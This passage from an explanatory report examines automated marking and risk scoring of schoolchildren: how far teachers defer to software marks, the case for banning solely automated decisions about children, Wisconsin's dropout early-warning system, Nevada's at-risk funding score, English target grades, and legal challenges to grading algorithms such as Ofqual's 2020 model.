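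The ICO's conditions apply to each decision, so some pupils in the class could have a human decision and others an automated one. Without a record, nobody can tell which pupils are which. Because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, it is sensible for the school to treat all 30 marks as solely automated. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations presume any system on which people rely heavily is automated, and design the oversight to match.

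Ten minutes, or 20 seconds per answer, would be enough to review the software's marks if each of the 30 answers were a single line. It would also be enough if the teacher had already marked all 30 essays over the weekend and only needed to compare her marks with the software's.

Her agreement proves nothing by itself, and neither does that of the history teacher who confirmed 88 marks out of 90. The law blog Data Protection Report (2019) summarised an earlier ICO view that decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Evidence of assessment matters more than how often a reviewer agrees, and a teacher can provide it with a brief note on the essays she found difficult.

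Even a careful teacher's review is useful only if she can see everything the child wrote. If the program received only 64 of the child's 210 words and her screen shows only those, she will see a very short essay and agree that it deserves 2 out of 7.

### Whether teachers correct a machine's mistakes

The best direct evidence comes from Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to each mark one exercise that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The pupil had either four of the five answers right and deserved 8, or one right and deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm. They labelled every answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could find the fair mark by counting.

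| Deserved mark | Source of the suggested 5 | Average distance of the teacher's mark from the deserved mark |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.4 points |
| 8 | Algorithm | 1.6 points |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.9 points |
| 2 | Algorithm | 1.8 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers left a larger error if they thought it came from software. After adjustment for their subject, county and other characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was too generous, the difference between the labels was small and could easily have arisen by chance.

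The suggested mark was three points wrong, and under either label the teachers' own marks were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair one, a much larger error than the label explains. The experiment cannot show how much of that error the suggestion caused, because every teacher saw one. Some may have departed from the count deliberately, since several wrote that a grade should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's family circumstances.

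The researchers' explanation for the extra deference is less certain than the result. They attribute most of the deference to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability, but teachers in both versions rated a colleague's ability higher than the algorithm's. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly have served to justify decisions they had already made.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues advise caution about some of these comparisons. If the pattern is real, the teachers most likely to adopt marking software may also be the least likely to correct marks that are too harsh.

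The study was an online survey about an imaginary pupil, and real essays do not come with a list of correct answers. Vaguer criteria could lead teachers to rely more on the suggestion or more on their own judgment. A registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, should help clarify this, because a third of its teachers will mark without AI, a third will have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest will have an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh.

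Expertise alone does not seem to solve the problem. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Warnings may help. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that telling people about the AI's errors and biases reduced its influence on them. Nobody has yet shown that this works for teachers marking large numbers of essays.

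A reviewer who acts only on request is also drawn toward the first mark if she can see it. In England she has to see it, because her task is to judge whether a reasonable examiner could have given it.

### Marking without seeing the machine's mark

Blind re-marking prevents the first mark from influencing the second. A second marker receives the pupil's original work and the marking criteria, but not the first mark, the pupil's name or the reason for the check. If the two marks are close, the exam board can keep the first or take the average. If they are far apart, a senior marker decides.

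Having a person read and score every piece of work takes up most of the time that the software saved. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of a university class of 50 who each write 1,500 words. An instructor who reads every essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. A blind second marker doesn't have to write feedback but still has more than five hours of reading. For the class of ten-year-olds, reading and scoring might take an hour, compared with ten minutes to approve the software's scores.

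Human markers sometimes disagree with each other, so a gap between the blind mark and the software's mark shows only that the case is doubtful. The board then has to pay a senior marker as well. A blind marker also cannot check whether the software's stated reasons are true, because she has not seen them.

A quicker approach is for the teacher to mark five of the 30 essays blind and compare those marks with the program's. This should reveal a fault that affects the whole class, such as marking everyone a point too low, but it is much worse at finding rare errors. If the program has badly mismarked three essays, there is only a 43 per cent chance that the teacher's five include at least one of them. Under the ICO's draft, the other 25 marks would also remain solely automated.

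Teachers can also mark first and then use the software to find marks that deserve another look. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025), a study of exams, supports using AI in this way, as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies. This keeps the teacher's first judgment independent of the software's. The arrangement saves no marking time, so it will appeal more to schools that want better marks than to schools that want to cut marking costs.

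### The argument for a ban

If people often approve what software suggests, one response is to ban software from making important decisions about children on its own. The argument for this ban has four premises.

The argument for banning solely automated decisions about children starts with recital 71 of the GDPR, which says that such decisions, when they have serious effects, "should not concern a child." A government that adopted a ban would therefore be carrying out a principle that EU lawmakers have already endorsed. The objection is that a recital cannot create a rule by itself, and Article 22 does not mention children. Lawmakers chose not to put the sentence in the article, so the recital is better evidence that they were concerned about these decisions than that they intended to ban them.

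Regulators have not treated the recital as an absolute ban, so only new legislation can make it one. Under the 2018 guidance, organisations should generally not rely on the Article 22 exceptions for children, but may do so when necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. In the UK, the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* says that organisations may make automated decisions about children but should avoid it wherever possible, and must first assess the risks.

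The regulators have good reason to be flexible. If a stranger takes over a ten-year-old's school account at midnight, software should be able to lock it before staff are awake. A ban could include an exception for emergencies, but exam boards would then ask for exceptions too. Supporters of a ban can reply that advice has not produced consistent practice. The ICO (2026) itself refers in a draft impact assessment to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

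Supporters also argue that children are less able to object, so their protection should not depend on their objecting. This argument has less force in the EU, where the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in SCHUFA as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It has more force in the UK, where the ICO described the recent reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy.

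A nine-year-old does not challenge a careless human examiner either, so banning automated marking would not make children more likely to object. Children's difficulty in objecting is therefore a better reason to notify families clearly and to check some marks without waiting for a request, whether a person or a machine gave them.

The last premise is that some judgments need a person who knows the child. One teacher in the Greek study asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would "be married off at 12" if the school held her back. No marking engine would have this information, which is plainly relevant to whether she should repeat the year.

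Its relevance to her mark is less clear. Exam boards usually hide pupils' identities from examiners because knowing a child can lead to favouritism as well as understanding. If a teacher raises the girl's history mark to save her from marriage, the mark no longer shows how much history she knows. The premise supports a human decision about repeating a year, special education or a vocational track much more than it supports human marking of an anonymous exam script.

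### What a ban would cost

Human markers are inconsistent, so banning automated marking would not necessarily make marks more accurate. Ofqual's research estimated that, in some subjects, students had little more than a 50% chance of getting the grade that senior examiners would have given. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, which reports randomised trials with university students, found a tiny average difference between AI's grades and instructors', though a small average can hide large errors for individual students. The researchers add that people's judgment drifts when they are tired, while software applies the same approach each time, but they did not test fatigue.

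This objection defeats the claim that people mark better, but a ban can also be justified because human examiners can be held responsible. A family can ask an examiner what she was thinking, and an exam board can retrain her. That is worth something, though probably not much to parents if the examiner hurried through their child's script among several hundred others.

Human marking is also slower and more expensive. A state could find the extra money that the Texas agency estimates it would need to have people score everything. But a ministry with a fixed budget might respond to a ban by setting fewer essays and more multiple-choice questions, which would give children less practice in writing. A similar UK ban would probably still allow machine marking of multiple-choice answers, because under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule set by a person is not making its own decision.

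The most serious objection to a ban on solely automated decisions is that it would give schools an even stronger reason to have someone click "approve" without a real review, and the pupil could then lose her extra rights. Palmiotto (2024), a law scholar who studied automated systems in migration and asylum, argues that the legal definitions already fail to capture systems that assist officials instead of replacing them. Marking software that a teacher supervises is this kind of system.

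Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making the pupil's rights apply whenever software is used, whether or not a person signs the result. The AI Act's right to an explanation of high-risk decisions already works roughly this way. A ban would then do less harm, because a school would gain little by evading it. It would also be less necessary for exam marks, since every pupil could see the reasons and ask for a person to review the mark.

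The case for banning fully automated decisions is convincing when they determine what happens to a child next, because a person can use knowledge that the software lacks. The case is weak for marks on existing work, where a careful blind check of some marks would probably correct more errors than a hurried human review of all of them.

### Human decisions only where stakes are high

One compromise is to let software decide minor matters and require a person to decide serious ones. But how serious a decision is depends as much on the child's situation as on the test. The same reading score might put one girl in a remedial class and change nothing for her friend at another school. The ICO lists awarding grades and personalised learning among the matters that may be significant, and notes that even a decision of little general importance can seriously affect a child. If an organisation cannot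 tell which people a decision will seriously affect, it should give all of them the safeguards.

A series of minor marks can also lead to an important decision. Suppose software marks 20 quizzes over a year and the average determines a boy's maths group. A rule applied to each quiz separately would never require human review, because no single quiz matters much. It is better to require human review when the school uses the marks, and to let the reviewer see the quizzes as well as the average. Guidance that the Dutch regulator published in July 2025 supports this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs.

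### Automatic review near a boundary

Texas already sends some essays to a person when a pupil is one point short of the next level. This approach suits software that makes small errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI agent with a human marker on 20 students' handwritten university exams. The AI gave about two-thirds of a mark more on average. The researchers concluded that the AI was reliable enough to assist a marker but not to replace one for students near a grade boundary.

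Checking only the scripts close to a grade boundary can miss larger errors. In research reported by the University of Cambridge, AI marks bunched towards the middle, and every system tested gave an essay worth 75 out of 100 several points less. If the top grade starts at 70 and the software gives such an essay 67, a check on scripts within one mark of the boundary will miss it. The exam board should decide how far from the boundary to check based on the size of the errors it finds in a blind sample, separately for strong and weak work.

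Boards can also choose scripts for human review by how uncertain the marks are. The physics study *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) ranks answers by how much several AI markers disagree, so that people can mark the most disputed ones. This finds some errors far from any grade boundary but misses those that all the AI markers share, so the board would still need to review a random sample.

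Automatic human checks on some scripts create a legal anomaly in the UK. If a person has properly checked the script of a pupil who scored 69, her mark is no longer solely automated and she loses the right to demand a review, while a pupil who scored 55 and whose script nobody read keeps that right. An exam board can easily remove the anomaly by offering everyone the same review.

According to the ICO, an organisation must normally answer a request for human intervention within a month, but it can take two more months if the request is complex. A pupil who asked on results day in August 2026 could have waited until mid-November. Human review before results day, without pupils having to ask for it, avoids this wait.

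### No lower score on review

Texas never lowers a score when it rescores a test, but exam boards in England can. A guarantee against lower marks matters more for children than for adults, because a parent or school often takes the risk on the child's behalf. It would probably also be most helpful to the families who are least sure of their case.

A guarantee that a review cannot lower a mark raises marks on average, even when the first mark was fair. Suppose two equally careful markers grade an essay, and each one's marks vary around the deserved mark with a standard deviation of two marks. Keeping the higher of the two adds about 1.1 marks on average. Averaging them doesn't raise marks overall, and it reduces the typical error from 2 marks to 1.4, so it is more accurate but less generous to the pupil who asks for a review.

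When a test has no limit on how many pupils can pass, the extra mark usually harms no other pupil. It can occasionally harm the pupil who gets it, if a struggling reader moves just above the pass mark and loses the extra lessons she needed. When pupils compete for a fixed number of places, using the average is fairer to the others.

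## Predictions and risk scores that are never announced as decisions

Someone has to issue a result before anyone can review it. Early-warning scores, target grades and reading levels often go to teachers as background information, and families may never see them. A 13-year-old on a list of likely dropouts may get no letter, so there is no date from which the time for an appeal could run. If her school later leaves her out of an advanced maths course, her parents will hear that her teachers thought she wasn't ready, but they may not hear about the list.

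If the list leads her teachers to expect less of her and set her easier work, they may help make the prediction come true, while extra help may make it wrong. Data protection law may treat a score as a decision if adults rely heavily on it, but her family would have to know the score exists before they could contest it.

### How an early-warning score is built

By the 2014–15 school year, just over half of the respondents to a US government survey had an early-warning system. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites that figure and examines the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department launched in 2012.

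1. **Inputs.** It gathered more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil. They included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, as well as race, sex, family income and features of the school such as its size.
2. **Training.** Software looked for patterns among five earlier year groups whose graduation results were already known. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14, learned from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.
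3. **Score.** Each pupil got a number from 0 to 100. A 60 meant that similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time 60 per cent of the time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for schools.
4. **Threshold.** The department drew a line at 78.5 and allowed a margin of error, usually about three points. A pupil was high risk if her score plus the margin fell below the line, low risk if her score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk in between.
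5. **List.** Twice a year, schools received a colour-coded list of their pupils, as described in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The department recommended that they start with the high-risk group but did not require it.

Under these rules, a girl with a score of 75 was labeled "high risk" even though the model predicted a 75% chance that she would graduate on time. The department had chosen the cutoff to put a suitable number of pupils in each category, and schools could change it.

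### How many flagged pupils would have been fine

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 Wisconsin pupils from eighth grade to the end of high school. The table applies their rounded percentages to 1,000 pupils.

| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The system sorted pupils well, since those in the high-risk group were about ten times as likely as those in the low-risk group not to graduate on time. But seven in ten high-risk pupils did graduate on time, and 25 of the 68 pupils who did not graduate on time had a reassuring label.

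Some of the 77 may have graduated because the flag brought them help. To test this, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, who were almost identical except for the label. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the margin of uncertainty ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12. If the effect were the same for all 110 flagged pupils, about five of the 77 would have graduated on time because of the flag. At the top of the range it would be 13, and at least 64 would have graduated on time without it.

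The same comparison is the best evidence on whether these predictions caused the outcomes they predicted. If the label had lowered teachers' expectations enough to matter, pupils just inside the high-risk group should have graduated less often than those just outside it, but they graduated slightly more often. The result does not rule out a small harm, and it covers only pupils near the cutoff. Schools may have treated a pupil with a score of 40 quite differently from one with 75. The researchers looked at graduation but not at which courses schools let pupils take.

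Randomised trials elsewhere have also found limited benefits. In one trial summarised by Perdomo and colleagues, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

Little is known about what Wisconsin's schools did for the pupils on their lists. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record the help pupils then received.

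### False alarms and race

In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an investigative technology news site, that the Wisconsin system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils in the state's own analysis. A false alarm is a case where the system predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, but the pupil did.

Perdomo and colleagues found a racial gap that seems to run in the opposite direction. The scores understated almost every pupil's chance of graduating on time, but most of all for White pupils. Among pupils whose real chance was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of about 35 and other pupils about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White pupils before others equally at risk.

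Both findings can be true if the state calculated false alarms as a share of all pupils who graduated on time. Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pupils, of whom 950 and 750 graduate on time. The system flags 50 White pupils, 40 of whom graduate on time, and 400 Black pupils, 240 of whom do. Flagged Black pupils are then more likely than flagged White pupils to miss on-time graduation (40 per cent against 20), but 32 per cent of the Black pupils who graduate on time were flagged, against 4 per cent of the White pupils who do.

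Which gap matters more depends on how schools respond to a flag. Tutoring for flagged pupils would leave out those ranked too low to get it, while lower expectations would harm those flagged by mistake. The state kept no record of what schools did, so nobody can say which of these describes Wisconsin. The Markup's summary that the algorithms "don't work" is harsher than the evidence supports, since the scores did rank pupils by risk and may have helped a few of them.

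The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, along with those of a related system that predicted college readiness. In a letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and did not mention race or accuracy among its reasons. In August 2026 it still stated on its website that it was evaluating the systems' future, and advised schools to rely on local data in the meantime.

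### Nevada: a score that moves money

Nevada is the only US state that uses a company's prediction to distribute school funding. Infinite Campus, which supplies the software Nevada's schools use for pupil records, calculates a "GRAD score" for each pupil. The Nevada Independent describes it as a number from 50 to 150, based on 75 factors, that indicates how likely the pupil is to graduate. Each year, on or around 1 October, the state sets a cutoff score for the lowest fifth of pupils and counts those at or below it as "at risk". In the 2025 financial year, school districts received an extra $3,294 for each at-risk pupil who did not already bring in money for special education or for learning English.

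Before the change, the state counted pupils as at risk if they qualified for free or cheaper school meals. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the at-risk total dropped from 288,000 in 2023 to about 63,000 in 2024. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now's *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students* gives a starting figure of 271,618, which leaves out pupils already funded under another category. On either count, the new definition removed more than 200,000 children from the at-risk group without anyone reassessing their circumstances.

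The smaller group's membership also changes quickly. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report for the state by the research organisation WestEd, found that 63,047 pupils were eligible in 2022–23 and 60,793 a year later. Between those years, nearly 17,000 pupils, 27 per cent of the first group, lost the status because their score no longer qualified, and about 19,000 others gained it. If the state had instead counted children whose families receive certain public benefits, a measure known as direct certification, only 12 per cent would have lost the status in this way.

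Educate Nevada Now argues that pupils lose the money as soon as it starts to help them. Some probably do, but the report does not show how many. A pupil can also lose eligibility without improving, because a rule that picks the lowest fifth depends on other pupils' scores. If her score stays at 73 while the cut-off falls from 74 to 72, she no longer qualifies.

Tanner and colleagues did not test whether the scores are accurate. They argue that the score is a more precise guide to need than family income, while stating that this assumes the company's algorithm identifies risk correctly. They found that 60 per cent of at-risk pupils were at the lowest level in English tests, compared with 26 per cent of other pupils. But academic performance is one of the score's inputs, so this kind of link would appear even if the score were poor at predicting graduation.

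Here a family that wanted to contest the score would have to argue that their child is worse off than the software suggests. In Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, a principal describes a homeless pupil who does not qualify for the funding, though the school has struggled to keep the pupil on track. If the score is wrong, the family could hardly find the mistake among some 70 data points. Charlie Kratsch, the founder of Infinite Campus, has argued that the model's specific workings are proprietary, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported. Even if the family won, the money would go to the district, which would not have to spend it on that pupil.

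Nevada has been slow to correct the rule. Its Commission on School Funding voted in March 2024 to take the lowest-fifth limit out of the law and let the State Board of Education set the number. A 2025 law, SB 460, told the commission to review the definition of "at risk" and how well it works, according to minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). In April 2026 its working group was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved. The commission may request only one bill draft per session, and *Bill Draft Request* (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2026), its May slides, lists the limit as one of four candidates.

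### Target grades in English schools

Pupils in England face a milder version of this. Many secondary schools set each pupil a target grade for every GCSE, based on the tests she took at 11. The school, or an organisation such as the Fischer Family Trust, a charity that supplies many schools with estimates, looks up the GCSE grades that pupils across the country with similar test results went on to get. Some schools then set the target a little higher.

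Suppose 100 pupils had the same results at age 11, and in GCSE maths 30 got a 5, 40 did better and 30 did worse. A target of 5 is a sensible summary of the group but is wrong for 70 of its members. In 2020, Ofqual thought individual predictions of this kind were too unreliable to override teachers' rankings. Schools can use them daily because a target isn't a grade and doesn't appear on any certificate.

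Families usually do see the target on a school report, so notice is less of a problem here than in Wisconsin. The problem arises when a school uses the target to make another decision. GCSE maths has two tiers, and the highest grade available in the easier one, the foundation tier, is a 5. If a school enters everyone with a target of 4 for that tier, a girl who could have got a 6 gets a 5, and her result makes the target look about right. Appealing to the exam board won't help her parents, because the board did not set the target. They have a better chance if they contest the choice of tier before the school enters her, using her mock exam as evidence.

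They should also ask what evidence the target is based on. The government cancelled the tests pupils take at age 11 in 2020 and 2021, so most pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had no results from them. Their schools had to use other evidence, such as reasoning tests bought from a company. Two pupils with the same ability could have different targets just because their schools had bought different tests.

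### Software that places a child at a level

Learning software places children more often, and usually less formally. A program tests a seven-year-old's reading, puts her at a level and chooses her lessons. Many programs test again every few months, so a wrong level, unlike a wrong label in a file, can be corrected without anyone challenging it. But if a child placed too low sees only easy passages between tests, her teacher will see little sign in her daily work that she could manage harder ones.

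Nevada has unusually good evidence on how much a child's level depends on which test is used. Washoe County, the district around Reno, gave more than 16,000 pupils in kindergarten to third grade two commercial reading tests, i-Ready and MAP. The Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025) record that the tests agreed on whether a pupil was proficient more than 80 per cent of the time, and in some cases up to 90 per cent. The district's research director, Laura Davidson, considered the tests equivalent, and they probably are for comparing schools. But at that level of agreement, about 1,600 to 3,200 of the 16,000 children were proficient on one test and not on the other.

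The Board approved i-Ready in July 2025 for the state's programme on reading by third grade, with a cutoff at the 40th percentile. When a child scores below the cutoff, a letter goes home, and the parents can ask for the other test or ask the teacher to listen to the child read. Testing everyone twice would be a poor use of time, since Davidson put the lost teaching at three to six hours per pupil, but a second test for the few whose parents object would take little time overall. Parents get no such letter when the software moves a child down a level mid-term.

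### Telling families without labelling the child

People can contest a prediction only if they are told about it, and the best argument against telling them is that the news could itself do the damage. A 12-year-old who learns that a computer has rated her likely to drop out may believe it. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports the reactions of two Black pupils from Wisconsin who heard about the state's scores only late in their second-to-last year of high school. One objected to labels that "make people feel less than". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further, arguing that dropout predictions reproduce injustice however accurate they are and continue an old habit of stigmatising the "dropout". On that view, the remedy is to stop making the predictions.

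Schools can also argue that early help needs no consent. A teacher who sees a boy struggling with fractions can help him without asking permission. If software that detected the same problem triggered a formal letter and a waiting period, fewer children would get help.

This is a good argument against sending every family the score or delaying help until they reply. It is a much weaker argument against telling families what the school has noticed and plans to do. A school could write, "Sam missed 18 days last year and his reading score fell, so we have booked him a tutor on Tuesdays. Please tell us if we have any of this wrong." The letter contains no label, his parents can check both facts, and the tutoring can start the same week. Wisconsin could easily have sent such letters, because its dashboard already broke each pupil's risk down into attendance, discipline, changes of school and test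 results.

Keeping a score from families does not prevent stigma, since staff still see the list of flagged children. When a school uses a score to keep a child out of something, such as an advanced course, the family needs to see the score, because the label is already putting the child at a disadvantage.

### Adding context and retiring old scores

Suppose Sam missed those 18 days because of an operation. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people complete incomplete data about themselves, including by adding a statement, whether or not anyone has taken a decision. American parents who lose a hearing over a school record can also add a statement to it. But a model trained on attendance figures does not use the statement, so Sam's name will be on the next list too. Both rights are of little use unless someone at the school reads the statement, decides whether the flag still makes sense and, if not,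 removes it.

Old scores should also expire. In 2020–21, Wisconsin had no test results from the previous spring because of the pandemic, so it scored eighth-graders partly on tests from sixth grade. In Nevada, more than a quarter of at-risk pupils no longer had a qualifying score a year later, so a two-year-old flag is a poor guide to a pupil's current risk. A school could delete individual scores at the end of each year and keep anonymous copies to check accuracy. It would lose little, because it would still have the attendance and test records.

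Nevada also shows the danger of tying help too closely to a current score. The label can lapse after a year, but a pupil who has just begun to improve may need her tutor for longer.

### Banned inputs and challenges to the whole model

A child can dispute a recorded absence but not her race or sex, which is a reason to leave race and sex out of the model. Critics in Nevada asked whether a girl should count as lower risk than a boy with the same record merely because girls do better on average. The answer depends on how schools use the score. If they use it to decide who gets help, leaving sex out would overstate girls' risk and understate boys', and some boys who need support would lose their place to girls who don't. If they use it to limit what pupils may do, pupils have a strong claim to be judged on their own records.

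Banning race as an input would also achieve less than it seems to. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about Wisconsin's schools and districts contain most of the information about who will graduate, and that among pupils in the same school environment, race, sex and test scores are only weakly related to graduation. A model without race as an input could still use the share of non-White pupils in each year group.

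Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state could direct help to schools without using individual scores. In their analysis, this would have reached a group of pupils at least as suitable for help. Five schools account for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts. No child would be labelled, so none would need to contest a label. The disadvantage is that a struggling pupil at a thriving school would depend on her teachers to notice her without a list of pupils at risk. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against assuming that the result holds in a place as different from Wisconsin as New York City.

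Where a state does keep individual scores, the most useful challenge is to the model, because no single child can prove that a 30 per cent risk was wrong. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) describes a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which used Wisconsin as an example of discrimination that existing civil rights law ought to prevent. In Nevada, Educate Nevada Now (2024) used a public records request to obtain a promotional video in which Infinite Campus offered to have its score "adjusted to meet the bandwidth" of pupils a customer wanted to serve. The video is evidence about where the state chose to draw its line, which people can dispute without knowing how the algorithm works.

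Groups could more easily bring such challenges if states published, for each group of pupils, how many the system flagged, how many of those graduated on time anyway, and what help they received. A state with a scoring system already has the data for the first two, but it would have to ask schools to record the help they gave.

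## Who enforces these rights, and how

When a school or exam board refuses to correct a judgment, a family needs someone who can order the correction, such as a judge, a data protection authority, an exam regulator or the government department that pays for the test. Few of them work quickly enough. A level results come out in mid-August, and universities generally settle conditional places by about the end of the month, so a pupil who wins in October usually has to wait a year for a place.

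### The claims against Ofqual in August 2020

The first legal letter about the 2020 grades came from Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London who had little to gain because he did well under the algorithm. According to Statewatch's *Legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers' exams* (2020), his lawyers wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, the day before results. They wrote again two days later. The campaign group Good Law Project wrote on behalf of pupils who had each lost at least two grades. One had three Es where his school had estimated three Bs, according to Landmark Chambers' *A level results system*.

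The lawyers relied mainly on Ofqual's statutory powers, discrimination law and data protection. *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* (Greater Manchester Combined Authority, 2020) contains the fullest version of the argument about powers. A 2009 Act requires Ofqual to secure qualifications that give "a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding". The authority argued that earlier pupils' results cannot indicate what this year's pupil knows. Ofqual could have replied that the same Act requires consistent standards over time, and that the education secretary had told it to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. But he had also asked for grades based on schools' judgments of their pupils, so both sides could cite his instructions.

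The authority's case was weaker when it attacked the narrow right of appeal. The education secretary had asked for appeals to be limited to whether the boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly. He said he wanted to stop appeals from overturning teachers' professional judgment, but that reason makes little sense as a defence of a formula that overrode their judgment.

On discrimination, the authority pointed out that large sixth-form colleges, which the model treated less generously than small classes, teach more pupils from ethnic minorities. In *A-Level results*, D'Souza and Park (2020) put the average downgrade from teachers' estimates at 10.4 per cent for poorer pupils and 8.3 per cent for better-off ones. Ofqual's comparison with earlier exam results had shown no widening of the gap between these groups. Even if the court had accepted the claimants' comparison,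 Ofqual could have argued that consistent standards justified the difference. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in equality law, so the authority had to argue that ignoring it was irrational, which is much harder to prove.

The data protection claim would have tested Ofqual's statement that people had made the decisions. In *Is the 2020 A Level 'standardisation model' open to challenge* (2020), the law firm Bindmans thought this was perhaps the most promising ground for a challenge, partly because Norway's regulator had already objected to the International Baccalaureate's similar method.

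No court heard any of these arguments. The government gave way less than 24 hours before Parfitt-Ford's lawyers planned to file their claim, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). Foxglove, the non-profit organisation that supported him, presents the reversal as a victory in *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!*. But more than 250,000 people had also signed his petition and Scotland had already backed down, so it is unclear how much the lawyers' letters contributed. An exam regulator could still adopt a similar model, since there is no ruling for or against it.

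### What a court case would have cost and achieved

An earlier dispute suggests how long the case might have taken. Pupils, schools and councils challenged the grade boundaries used for the August 2012 GCSE English results. The court heard the claims that December and dismissed them in February 2013, six months after the results (Elias, 2013, *LB Lewisham & Ors v AQA, Edexcel, Ofqual & Ors*).

Judges can rule much faster in an emergency, but a fast ruling might not have helped much. In a judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully, a court normally cancels an unlawful decision and sends it back to that body. If a judge had cancelled the A level grades in late August, pupils would have had no grades until Ofqual produced new ones. The threat of a case probably worked better than a judgment would have, because ministers could replace the grades the same day. Even so, Good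 Law Project expected that other pupils would already have taken places at Oxford and Cambridge.

Claimants must act promptly, within three months at most, and the loser usually pays the winner's costs, a risk few families would take over one grade. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers worked on conditional fees, but he still sought £25,000 on GoFundMe in case he lost.

Evidence can also arrive too late for a court claim. On 15 August 2020 someone asked Ofqual how many grades the model had raised and lowered at each school. Ofqual refused, first because it considered the figures personal data and then because releasing them might damage teachers' trust. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2021), dated 5 August 2021, ordered Ofqual to release them, almost nine months after the three-month limit for a court claim had expired.

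### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

A court in Texas has ruled on a secret scoring system, though it rated teachers rather than children. Houston's school district used software called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and considered low scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software company, SAS, kept the code secret. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

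In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected most of the union's claims but allowed its due process claim to go to trial. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the state takes away something protected, such as a public job. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available, so a teacher with a wrong score had no way to prove it. The judge did not require SAS to publish its code, reasoning that a district that cannot let teachers check a score should instead stop using it for decisions about their jobs. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not verify.

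Other courts can follow the ruling but do not have to, and the dispute lasted more than three years. A pupil would also need to show that she had something comparable to a job at stake. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court accepted that Florida pupils had a protected interest in a high school diploma when the state made it depend on a new test. A pupil could probably not claim such an interest in a risk score or a place in an advanced maths class.

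### Gothenburg: proof left to a parent

In 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden, used an algorithm to assign children to schools. It measured distance in a straight line, although a river divides the city, so some children received places at schools that were close on a map but a long journey away. The algorithm did not judge ability, but the court case is relevant because its outcome depended on who had to prove that the software was wrong.

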